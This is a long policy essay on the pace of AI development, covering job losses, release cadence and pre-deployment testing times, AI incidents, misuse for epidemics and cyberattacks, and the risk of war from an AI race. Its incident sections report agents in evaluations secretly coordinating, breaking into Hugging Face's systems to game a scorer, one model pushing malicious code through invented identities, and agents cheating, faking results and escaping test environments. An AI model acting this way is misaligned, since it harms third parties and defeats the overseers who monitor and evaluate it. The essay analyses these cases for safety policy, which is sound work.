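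Governments could share some of the gains with workers. Amodei proposes wage insurance, which pays people part of the difference when they have to take a lower-paid job, and tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs. If AI permanently reduces the need for workers, he proposes a long-term income for a large share of them, funded by taxes on the companies that profit or on capital gains.

Paying $40,000 a year to everyone out of work would cost about $370 billion a year in the fast case, with 9.3 million people out of work, and about $50 billion a year in the slow case. The larger sum would be nearly 2 per cent of GDP in a country that produced as much per worker as the United States does, or about three times the gain that Furman attributes to the AI boom so far. Rapid growth could cover either cost if it came soon enough and the government taxed it.

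Money may not prevent all the deaths. Sweden had generous unemployment benefits in the late 1980s, and men there still died at a higher rate after their workplaces closed. Amodei thinks purpose matters even more than income. He thinks policy cannot directly provide purpose, but can give people more time by slowing job losses. He notes that Congress can take several years to act. In Pennsylvania, death rates rose most in the first year after a layoff, so benefits that began a few years later would have missed the most dangerous period.

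## Do shorter release cycles lead to more accidents and misuse?

Accidents and misuse may depend on how carefully companies test their models and safeguards before release. Companies release models much more often than they did in 2024, but they don't publish the figures that would show whether this has led to more harm.

### Total harm and harm per use

The total harm from AI in a year depends on three quantities:

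Total harm = number of deployments × uses per deployment × harm per use

A deployment here means any time someone puts a model to work, including tests inside a company. Faster releases mean more deployments by definition. Each model then spends less time in use before it is replaced, which lowers the number of uses per deployment, although better models may attract more users. Harm per use could rise or fall. Less testing may leave more faults in a model, but users get fixes sooner. A more capable model may do more damage when something goes wrong or when a criminal uses it.

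Suppose a company releases two models a year, people use its models two billion times a year, and one use in a million causes serious harm. That makes 2,000 harms a year. The company then switches to eight models a year, annual use rises to three billion, and harm per use falls by a fifth. Harms rise by 20 per cent to 2,400 a year, even though each use is safer. The faster schedule prevented 600 harms a year if use would have reached three billion anyway, but added 400 if use grew only because of the new models.

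### Have release cycles and testing times become shorter?

Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts flagship models from seven large AI labs. The labs released 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 in the first half of 2026, and the average gap between releases fell from 29 days to 14 and then to eight. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, which covers ten labs and more kinds of release, also shows a rise, from 55 releases in 2024 to 84 in 2025.

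The eight-day gap is measured across the industry, so a single company may take much longer to build and test a model. If all seven labs had released at the same rate, each would have gone from one flagship about every seven months in 2024 to one every eight weeks in early 2026. But their rates differ, and the business professor Ethan Mollick wrote in June 2026 that only Anthropic and OpenAI were releasing models faster. *Plotting AI model release cadence* checked this against release dates since 2023 and likewise found two labs speeding up and three not.

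Testing time is harder to trace. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, collects the published figures for how long outside testers had each model before release. The testers include METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Model | Released | Outside tester | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
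| o1-preview (OpenAI) | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | METR | About a week |
| o3 and o4-mini (OpenAI) | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | September 2025 | AISI | Less than a week |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | November 2025 | AISI | 8 days |
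| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | February 2026 | AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |

On these figures, testing windows were already short in late 2024 and have not shrunk steadily since. The larger drop came earlier. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 about seven months before its March 2023 release. The list is incomplete because many companies publish no duration, and miclchen compiled it with an AI model and spot-checked the results. Still, nearly every window is well short of the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice describes as appropriate for most serious risks.

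In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026), some testers say they now get days to test a model where they used to get weeks. A Financial Times report quoted in EA Crux Project's *Lab Behavior & Industry* reported the same complaint about OpenAI in 2025. Its sources said o3 was tested for less than a week, but METR says it had three weeks.

Testers also get less done in a week than they once did. Harder tests need more computing power, and several testers often share one connection to the model, so they run into usage limits. Apollo Research, a safety lab, declined to give a formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 because it expected the necessary experiments to take significant time to develop.

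There has been some movement toward slower releases. In late June 2026, OpenAI announced that the US government had asked it to stagger the release of its newest model to allow for safety evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*.

### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, agreed with their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

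OpenAI explained what had happened in a post called *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in automated tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a launch measured flattery, and it chose to trust the users over the expert testers.

Haste may have contributed, since another week would have given the testers time to find out what was bothering them. But OpenAI launched despite their warning, and extra time helps only if the people in charge are willing to act on what testers find. It later said it would treat behaviour problems as a reason to block a launch, which it could also have done on the old schedule.

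The episode also illustrates the advantage of small releases. OpenAI had changed one version of one model, so it could restore the previous version within days. But ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even a three-day fault reached many people.

### Lawsuits over deaths linked to chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. They also alleged that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing of GPT-4o into one week to launch it before a rival Google product. Seven more suits in November 2025, four of them over deaths, made similar allegations. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused the boy's death.

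The evidence on testing time is mixed. The Washington Post reported in July 2024 that OpenAI had squeezed its own final safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week, and the company replied that it had not cut corners. According to miclchen, outside experts had been testing versions of the model since early March, about two and a half months before the launch. Both accounts can be true, because the early testing was on unfinished versions.

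It is also unclear whether more time would have revealed the danger. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. Testers could have found this by simulating long conversations, which takes some time but mainly requires thinking of it. Families have also sued Character.AI, which makes chatbot companions, mostly over how it designed a product that teenagers used. A later launch would not have changed that design.

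Individual deaths can't show how much chatbots change the suicide rate. About nine people in 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users by October 2025, so at that rate roughly 70,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if the chatbot had no effect. It might lower the risk by persuading people to seek help. If it instead raised the risk by 1 per cent, it would cause about 700 more deaths a year, or 7,000 over a decade. That would be a grave matter for a company, but it is only about 1 per cent of the 0.6 million deaths in the low estimate for a one-year delay in medicine.

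### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software, with some safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what happened next.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 AI agents were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them later attacked Hugging Face's systems. Their written reasoning suggests they were mostly looking for ways to trick the program that scored their tests. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the benchmark.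 OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

The best evidence of haste is in the timeline that OpenAI published.

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission.
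- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking tests and advised that the run need not stop.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal software service, and the next day OpenAI found that they had gained administrator access to it.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed the tests. Agents had built a new message board by the following day.
- On 19 July, an alert led OpenAI to the agents' activity, six days after they had last broken into Hugging Face.

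A company under less pressure might have kept the tests off for more than two days while it worked out what the agents had been doing. But OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or why it mattered, and that failure to pass on information could also happen in a slow organisation. Wijk and colleagues did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or decisions, so their report can't show whether haste was to blame.

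A longer wait before release would not have prevented the incident. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, and the harm happened during safety testing. For this reason, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argues that outsiders should test models during training.

Nobody was hurt in the incident, and Amodei describes the economic damage as minimal. He fears that a similar group of more capable agents could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within 6 to 12 months. The incident supports only part of that forecast. The agents were persistent and willing to break into other companies' systems, but they never found the general way of cheating they were looking for.

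### The July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute

Later the same month, AISI ran 122 attempts at a hacking exercise with seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions, in 10 of the attempts, in which agents went beyond the exercise and targeted real people or organisations. Seventeen of the actions involved Anthropic's Mythos 5. In the worst case, an agent proposed malicious code to a public software project and used invented identities to press a volunteer to accept it. The volunteer refused, and AISI has found no real-world harm.

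Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine of its 43 attempts, or 21 per cent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35 attempts, or 3 per cent.

AISI had deliberately left internet access open and asked the developers to switch off their filters. Mistakes in its instructions also made the exercise appear to have no legitimate solution, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked. Officials had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and AISI admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced".

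This is better evidence that pace matters than anything in the Hugging Face case, although it doesn't involve a rushed model release. AI improved faster than AISI, a careful public body, updated its procedures. A slower pace would have given AISI more time, but so would a rule that testers review their precautions whenever a stronger model arrives.

Anthropic has found four similar accidents of its own, in which models attacked real systems during hacking exercises because an outside partner had mistakenly left the models connected to the internet. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, offers a simpler explanation than haste for all these cases: "The common failure was that they weren't being monitored."

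### Rising counts of incidents and crimes

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms from AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, up 55 per cent from 233 in 2024. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

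ChatGPT's weekly users also doubled, from 400 million to 800 million, between February and October 2025. If reported incidents grew by 55 per cent while use doubled, incidents per user fell by more than a fifth, so the higher count doesn't prove that AI became more dangerous. The fall isn't proof of greater safety, though, because the database depends on what journalists report, and they may have grown tired of minor cases.

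Incident counts also rise when people search more thoroughly. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test records and found three of its four incidents. In August 2026 it found the fourth, which had happened in January, in records that the first search had missed. It then scanned 481 million records and found no other case as serious. A chart of incidents by date of discovery would show the January incident as a new accident in August.

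Criminal use is even harder to count. The FBI's report on internet crime in 2025 listed more than 22,000 complaints involving AI, with losses of nearly $900 million, about 4 per cent of all losses reported to the FBI. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the true share could be much higher. Some of these criminals would have cheated the same people without AI, so the harm added by AI is smaller than the losses. There is also no comparable figure for earlier years, so the trend can't be measured.

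Companies have also reported misuse in cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations and broken into a few. Anthropic could see this because the attackers were using its service, but nobody sees most of what people do with models they have downloaded.

Shorter release cycles probably matter less for fraud than for cyberattacks. A scammer can write convincing messages or imitate a voice with models that have been available for years, so delaying the next model would stop few scams. An attacker looking for unknown flaws in software gains much more from a stronger model, as do the people defending that software. Deliberate mass killing, the worst form of misuse, is too rare to appear in any of these counts.

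### Evidence that faster releases can help

*Accelerate* (Forsgren, Humble and Kim, 2018) reports that the teams that released software most often also had fewer failed releases and recovered from failures faster. Small changes are easier to check and reverse. However, good teams may simply release both more often and more reliably, and a company can't reverse the release of an AI model that people have already downloaded.

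Some newer models behave better. When Anthropic recreated one of its hacking incidents as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for its successors, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If that difference carries over to real work, a slower schedule would have left people using the worse model for longer.

The newer models' better behaviour in tests may not carry over to real use. They took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of being tested explains the improvement. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that, in AISI's replays of its incident, Mythos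 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. A model's statement that it is in a simulation is therefore a poor excuse for what it does there.

Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed behaviour this serious. The company had never tested with a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution, so repeating the old tests for another month would not have revealed the behaviour. Designing new tests also takes time, as Apollo's refusal to assess Opus 4.6 suggests, so extra weeks would help most if testers used them to look for new kinds of failure.

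The widest comparison between models is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring and crossing boundaries to finish the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was told to free up storage space and deleted a file another team was still using.

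OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that Mollick had picked out for speeding up their releases. We would expect the opposite if fast releases were the main cause of bad behaviour. The two companies may spend more than others on training models not to cheat, which could hide some of the harm that haste causes. Google's models also differ widely, with Gemini 4 Neon cheating in only 8.0 per cent of runs.

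*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, an earlier study by Britain's AISI, found that every model it checked sometimes tried to cheat in hacking tests, and that more capable models did not do so more often. AISI thinks that here, too, the differences between models depend largely on how each company trains them. It warns that faster releases may leave outside testers too little time to check whether a good score came from cheating.

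A model that rarely cheats can still do a lot of damage if people use it enough. If a company cut its model's cheating rate from 8 to 0.8 per cent while people gave it ten times as many tasks, the model would cheat on as many tasks as before. Cheating on a test is also only an indirect measure of harm, since most shortcuts hurt nobody.

### What data would settle the question?

Researchers would need to compare harm per use between models that were alike except in how much testing they had. For each model, they would need to know when the company finished it, how long inside and outside testers worked on it, which faults the company knew about at launch, how many times people used it, and how many serious harms followed, with the same definition of serious harm for every model. Companies hold most of this information. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same kind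 of access as employees, and those evaluators could check such figures if the company let them publish.

Researchers could adapt Carpenter's comparison of drugs approved near a deadline with other drugs by comparing models that companies released just before a rival's launch with models released at quieter times. However, the number of models is small. If 20 per cent of rushed models and 10 per cent of the others later turned out to have a serious fault, researchers would need about 200 models in each group to detect the difference by common statistical standards. Segreto's seven labs released 47 flagships in the 18 months to June 2026, and at the early 2026 pace they would need almost nine years to release 400.

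Companies could learn more quickly by experiment. Many already give a new model to some users before others, and they could choose at random who gets it immediately and who gets it after another month of testing and fixes. They could then compare how often each group receives dangerous advice, loses data or reports a serious problem. With millions of users in each group, even a harm that affected one person in 100,000 would show up. OpenAI has shown that such measurement is possible. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning. It also reported that an updated GPT-5 responded as intended in 91 per cent of the company's hardest test conversations on the subject, up from 77 per cent before the update.

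An experiment of this kind would measure common harms but could not measure the chance of a disaster that might happen once in ten years. It would also be wrong to run one if the company suspected the early version could cause such a disaster.

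## Could misuse of AI cause deaths on a mass scale?

An attack that kills a million people may never happen, or may happen once, so researchers estimate its expected deaths by multiplying its chance of happening by the number of people it would kill. If the yearly chance of such an attack rises by one percentage point, expected deaths rise by 10,000 a year (0.01 × 1,000,000). On average, the added risk would kill a million people in one year out of 100 and nobody in the other 99.

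Multiplying a disaster's annual probability by its death toll gives expected deaths per year, which can be compared with the lives a new drug saves each year. The result depends heavily on the assumed size of the disaster. Each percentage point of annual probability adds 1,000 expected deaths a year if the disaster would kill 100,000 people, and 500,000 if it would kill 50 million. Epidemics dominate the forecasts because a disease keeps spreading from person to person after an attack, while most other weapons kill only the people they reach.

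### Forecasts of a human-caused epidemic

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalists with strong forecasting records for the Forecasting Research Institute. It asked how likely people were to cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of solving laboratory problems.

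The experts also considered a world in which AI enabled half of non-experts to make a flu virus. Their median forecast for that world was 1.25 per cent, or 0.4 per cent with safeguards. The safeguards would require AI companies to keep their most capable models closed and stop users from getting around the safety rules, and the law would require sellers of synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders.

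Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, before the study came out. Given that result, the experts' answers would imply a risk of about 1.5 per cent, unless a high test score is a poor measure of how much AI helps people in a real laboratory.

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates the deaths expected from biological attacks by individuals or very small groups. Its model multiplies the number of people with the necessary skill by the share who would try in a given year, the chance that an attempt starts an epidemic, and the number of deaths per epidemic, for which the central assumption is 2.5 million. If AI gave many more science graduates the skill and also helped attackers plan, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent without added safeguards,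 and expected yearly deaths would rise from 2,000 to 14,000. Six experts and five skilled forecasters who reviewed the model estimated 8,000 deaths instead of 14,000.

Those death figures are medians, which understate expected deaths when a few possible outcomes are extremely bad. Righetti's 90 per cent range for the higher figure runs from 1,200 to 305,000 deaths a year. If the possible death tolls follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, a common assumption for skewed quantities, the average is nearly 60,000, about four times the median.

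The two estimates are similar but not independent, because Righetti also co-wrote the Forecasting Research Institute's study. Deliberate epidemics are so rare that both estimates rely mostly on judgment.

### Do today's models help novices?

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, again including Righetti, tested 153 people with little laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that resemble the steps of making a virus. Of these participants, 77 chosen at random could use leading AI models with the safety filters off, and the other 76 had only the internet. Four people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five without it (6.6 per cent).

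With so few successes, the trial could have missed a moderate benefit. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and a pooled analysis estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from a quarter less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

The result surprised forecasters. Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 77 people to predict it for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, and the median prediction for the AI group was 27 per cent. Virologists predicted 40 per cent. After seeing the results, the forecasters cut their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They had earlier estimated that the chance would be 0.7 per cent if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

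| Forecast | Event | Yearly chance without stronger AI | Yearly chance with stronger AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Human-caused epidemic that kills over 100,000 | 0.3% | 1.25% to 1.5% |
| Parry and colleagues, all forecasters | Human-caused outbreak that kills at least 100,000 or costs $1 trillion | 0.2% to 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Righetti | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.15% | 1.0% |
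| Righetti's reviewers | Epidemic started by a lone attacker or very small group | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The forecasts behind these medians vary widely. In the survey by Parry's team, a quarter of forecasters put the chance at 0.005 per cent or less and a quarter at 1 per cent or more, a 200-fold difference. The survey's definition of a human-caused outbreak also includes laboratory accidents, so only part of the baseline concerns misuse.

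Newer evidence makes the trial's results less reassuring. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed participants' conversations with the models and found that the AI had often given wrong advice, even on steps that needed no manual skill. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on computer-based biology problems. According to Scale Labs, which ran the study with the biosecurity group SecureBio, novices with AI consistently beat those with only internet search, and beat trained experts on several of the tests.

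Neither study shows that a novice could now carry out an attack. Forecasters who knew the 2025 result expected 7 per cent of the AI group to succeed if the study were repeated with 2026 models, rising to 11 per cent by 2030. These forecasts could be too low or too high, since the forecasters had badly underestimated AI's progress on the virology test and overestimated its help in the laboratory.

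The trial also left out the people best placed to do harm. METR (2026) notes that expert teams are harder to recruit and that success is harder to define in new research than in known procedures. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases in which people had used its models for work that could support biological weapons. Two of them involved research to enhance dangerous viruses, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Scientists may do such work to prepare for pandemics, and Anthropic could not easily determine intent. It did not consider the cases evidence of an imminent threat, but it said researchers associated with "state actors of concern" routinely evade its access controls.

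### Attacks on infrastructure

None of the forecasts in the table covers attacks on power, water or hospitals. Amodei gave the boldest warning, saying in September 2026 that within six to 12 months AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet, according to Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026). Such an attack would kill people mostly indirectly, for example by cutting off power to hospitals or disrupting emergency calls.

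Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes some of the attacks so far. Criminals broke into the systems of an airline and a technology provider, and claimed they could remotely control the current in an energy company's electric-car chargers. They mostly stole data and demanded money. The report describes no deaths from these intrusions.

Expected deaths from attacks on power grids are probably much lower than from epidemics. If a grid attack would kill 10,000 people, one extra percentage point of yearly risk adds 100 expected deaths, compared with 10,000 for an epidemic that would kill a million. Engineers can usually restore power within days or weeks, whereas an epidemic grows until people stop it. A failure that lasted months and covered several countries could be far deadlier, because food and medicine would run short.

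### Can faster AI outrun the defences?

Large trials take much longer than the days or weeks that AI companies often leave for testing before a release. METR notes that four new frontier models came out while the novice trial was running, and that preparing such a study took a team of four more than a year. Recent filters against questions about biological and chemical weapons probably took months to build. METR proposes running trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial reveals a danger, which works only if the company can still change the model after release.

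Defences outside the AI companies may take even longer to put in place. Harvard's Belfer Center recommends a central system for screening DNA orders, licences for sensitive laboratory equipment, and wider monitoring of wastewater and air for signs of disease. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes gaps in American DNA screening and in federal rules for risky research. Some of the safeguards on which the experts based their forecast of 0.4 per cent were therefore not in place in September 2026.

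Delaying AI that raises the risk of epidemics could save lives if work on safeguards continues as before. Suppose that AI able to raise the yearly chance of a large epidemic from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent arrives in 2027, and that safeguards which cut it to 0.4 per cent are ready in 2030. If the AI arrives a year later and the safeguards are still ready in 2030, the world spends two years at the higher risk instead of three. The chance of an epidemic in 2027 is then 0.95 percentage points lower, which saves about 24,000 expected lives at 2.5 million deaths per epidemic.

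If governments and companies respond to the delay by also finishing the safeguards a year later, the world still spends three years at the higher risk. The slowdown then saves only about 2,500 expected lives, because one year at 0.3 per cent risk replaces one year at 0.4 per cent.

Even 24,000 lives is only 4 per cent of the low estimate of 0.6 million for a one-year delay in medicine. To match that estimate, the epidemic would have to kill about 63 million people, well above the 100,000 to 10 million that Righetti considers likely. Using averages instead of medians might make the 24,000 several times larger, but it would have to be 25 times larger to reach 0.6 million.

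Worse assumptions can reverse this comparison. When Righetti includes AI that helps people find dangerous new viruses, the median rises to 50,000 expected deaths a year, and the top of the 90 per cent range is 984,000. At that upper end, one extra year of exposure could cause more deaths than medicine would prevent under the low estimate. Anyone who thinks this outcome is likely has a strong reason to favour slowing down, provided the extra time goes into defences. People who expect AI to do little for health over the decade would reach the same conclusion at a lower epidemic risk.

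### Does AI help defenders just as much?

Jason Kaelber, who uses AI to engineer proteins and studies how viruses jump between species, expects biology tools to produce cures before they produce harms. In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (2026), he argues that AI cannot yet invent a wholly new virus, and that attackers would still need materials from suppliers. Since the near-term danger resembles that of natural pandemics, he thinks the best defence is the ability to counter known viruses, which would save lives even if no attack came.

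The evidence only partly supports this. A vaccine that AI designs quickly must still go through trials and be manufactured. Even during the COVID-19 emergency, about eleven months passed between the publication of the virus's genome and the first authorisations of mRNA vaccines, and an epidemic can kill many people in that time. Monitoring may improve sooner. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found that AI could gather scattered reports of outbreaks faster than people could by hand, but its *AI can improve disease surveillance in Europe, but human oversight remains essential* (2026) says that such exploratory tools are not ready to work without human checks.

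Computer security gives more direct evidence about the balance between attack and defence, and some of it suggests that attackers currently have the advantage. Anthropic describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, whose AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malicious software and, if they could, rebuilt the software until it went undetected. Defenders used to slow such groups by publishing new ways to detect their tools, but this group could adapt faster than defenders could develop and distribute new detection methods.

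Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, and it can more easily see attackers who use its models than defenders who quietly stop an attack. Defenders can also use AI to find flaws before criminals do. But a software company may write a patch in a day and then wait months for every hospital to install it, and Anthropic reports that criminals race to exploit newly patched flaws. In both fields, AI speeds up designing a defence much more than putting it in place.

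### Would slowing careful developers slow everyone else?

Amodei (2026) points out in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can use an AI system to build a weapon depends on the safeguards its developer chose. Many organisations can now build powerful systems, and some publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run it. A user can then remove the safeguards cheaply.

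Even a careful company can do little to stop misuse once the work has moved elsewhere. Anthropic banned a customer who was using Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system itself ran on local models, so the ban did not stop it. Almost all the misuse Anthropic reported involved models below its most capable class, so delaying the next top model would have prevented little of it.

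Kaelber similarly doubts that pacing frontier models would hold back biological threats as it might hold back cyberattacks, because the most important tools for designing biological molecules are specialised programs rather than chatbots. His argument is more convincing for threats from skilled scientists than for threats from novices, who need someone to explain the work and correct their mistakes. In Righetti's model, such coaching accounts for much of the added risk.

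If the leading companies slowed down, rivals that train their own models on the answers of better ones would have less to copy. Anthropic lists this practice, called illicit distillation, among the abuses it has stopped. But developers who make progress by themselves would keep going and narrow the gap. The gap lets testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model and give governments some months to prepare before anyone can download a model that has it. If careful developers slowed down alone, defenders would lose part of that warning.

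Screening DNA orders works against every attacker who needs to buy DNA, whichever AI model gave the advice. A government could require screening without slowing any AI company, and the experts' forecasts suggest that screening and safeguards on the models would together remove most of the added risk.

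## Could a race to build AI lead to war?

Wars between great powers have killed far more people than terrorists have. The Second World War killed roughly 70 to 85 million, and the strongest states now have nuclear weapons. Some researchers fear that competition over AI, especially between the United States and China, will make another such war more likely. No states have yet fought over AI, so the argument depends mostly on theory and the history of earlier arms races.

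### Attacking before a rival becomes stronger

War destroys lives and wealth that both sides could have kept by making a deal. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives one reason states sometimes fight anyway. A state may expect a rival to become much stronger, and may not trust it to keep a deal once it has. The state then does better to fight at once, while it still has a good chance of winning. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because the rising state cannot bind itself to keep its promises later. German leaders had this fear in 1914, when they expected Russia's army and railways to be much stronger by 1917.

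Suppose two states dispute a territory worth 100 units, and a war over it would cost each of them 10. Each has a 50 per cent chance of winning today, so the first state can expect 40 from fighting now (50 − 10). The second state will soon have AI that cuts the first state's chance to 10 per cent. It could then expect 80 from fighting (90 − 10) and would accept no less, which would leave the first state with at most 20. The first state therefore gains by attacking now. Both would prefer a lasting deal that gave the first state 45 and the second 55 to war today, but the second would have no reason to honour it once its AI was ready.

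In this example, the first state attacks if its chance of winning is about to fall by more than 20 percentage points, because the two sides would together lose 20 units by fighting. Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the speed of the shift also matters. When power shifts gradually, the rising state can offer its rival enough each year to make peace worth more than war. If the shift is large and sudden, the rising state can't offer enough.

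Powell's result is the clearest theoretical reason to expect faster AI to raise the risk of war, but it concerns how fast one state gains on another, not when AI arrives. If the United States and China sped up together, the balance between them might not change. A slowdown that only delayed a sudden jump would delay the danger without removing it.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) applies the commitment problem to AI. It suggests that rivals of the United States may be tempted to attack in order to stop the country from acquiring AI that outperforms people at most mental work. They might even accept some risk of nuclear war if they thought their independence was at stake.

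Fearon himself doubts that AI will lead to this. In an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, he argues that AI is unlikely to free any country from the threat of nuclear retaliation. The country would have to find and destroy nearly all of an enemy's submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at once, without being able to rehearse the operation. It could instead try to build a perfect defence, but an enemy could get around that with decoys or by smuggling in small bombs. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite safe from invasion by far richer countries.

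Nuclear weapons make war much more destructive. If each state in the example lost 60 units by fighting instead of 10, the first state would expect a net loss of 10 from attacking now (50 − 60), so it would wait even if its rival were about to become far stronger.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a formal model to argue that nuclear deterrence won't carry over to a race for AGI. In a nuclear standoff, a state is indifferent between striking first and waiting when

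V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

Here V is the value of a successful strike, π is the chance that it destroys the enemy's arsenal, D is the damage from retaliation if it fails, and I is the upfront cost. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth attempting once V passes about 122. If the chance is 10 per cent, V must pass 9,100. A country that can retaliate therefore makes its enemy wait, and waiting is safe for both. In the paper's race for AGI, the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate, and the loser also suffers if the winner loses control of its AI. The conclusion depends on complete dominance, an assumption Fearon rejects.

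Leaders could still start a war over a danger that does not exist. Karl Mueller of the research organisation RAND points out in the same collection that their decisions depend on what they believe AI can do. He also notes that China may not want to attack. It could let American companies reach AGI first, copy their work, and try to make better use of it. A 2025 article by Mueller and RAND colleagues is titled *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't*.

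### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states could use the fear of a rival's AI to restrain each other. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

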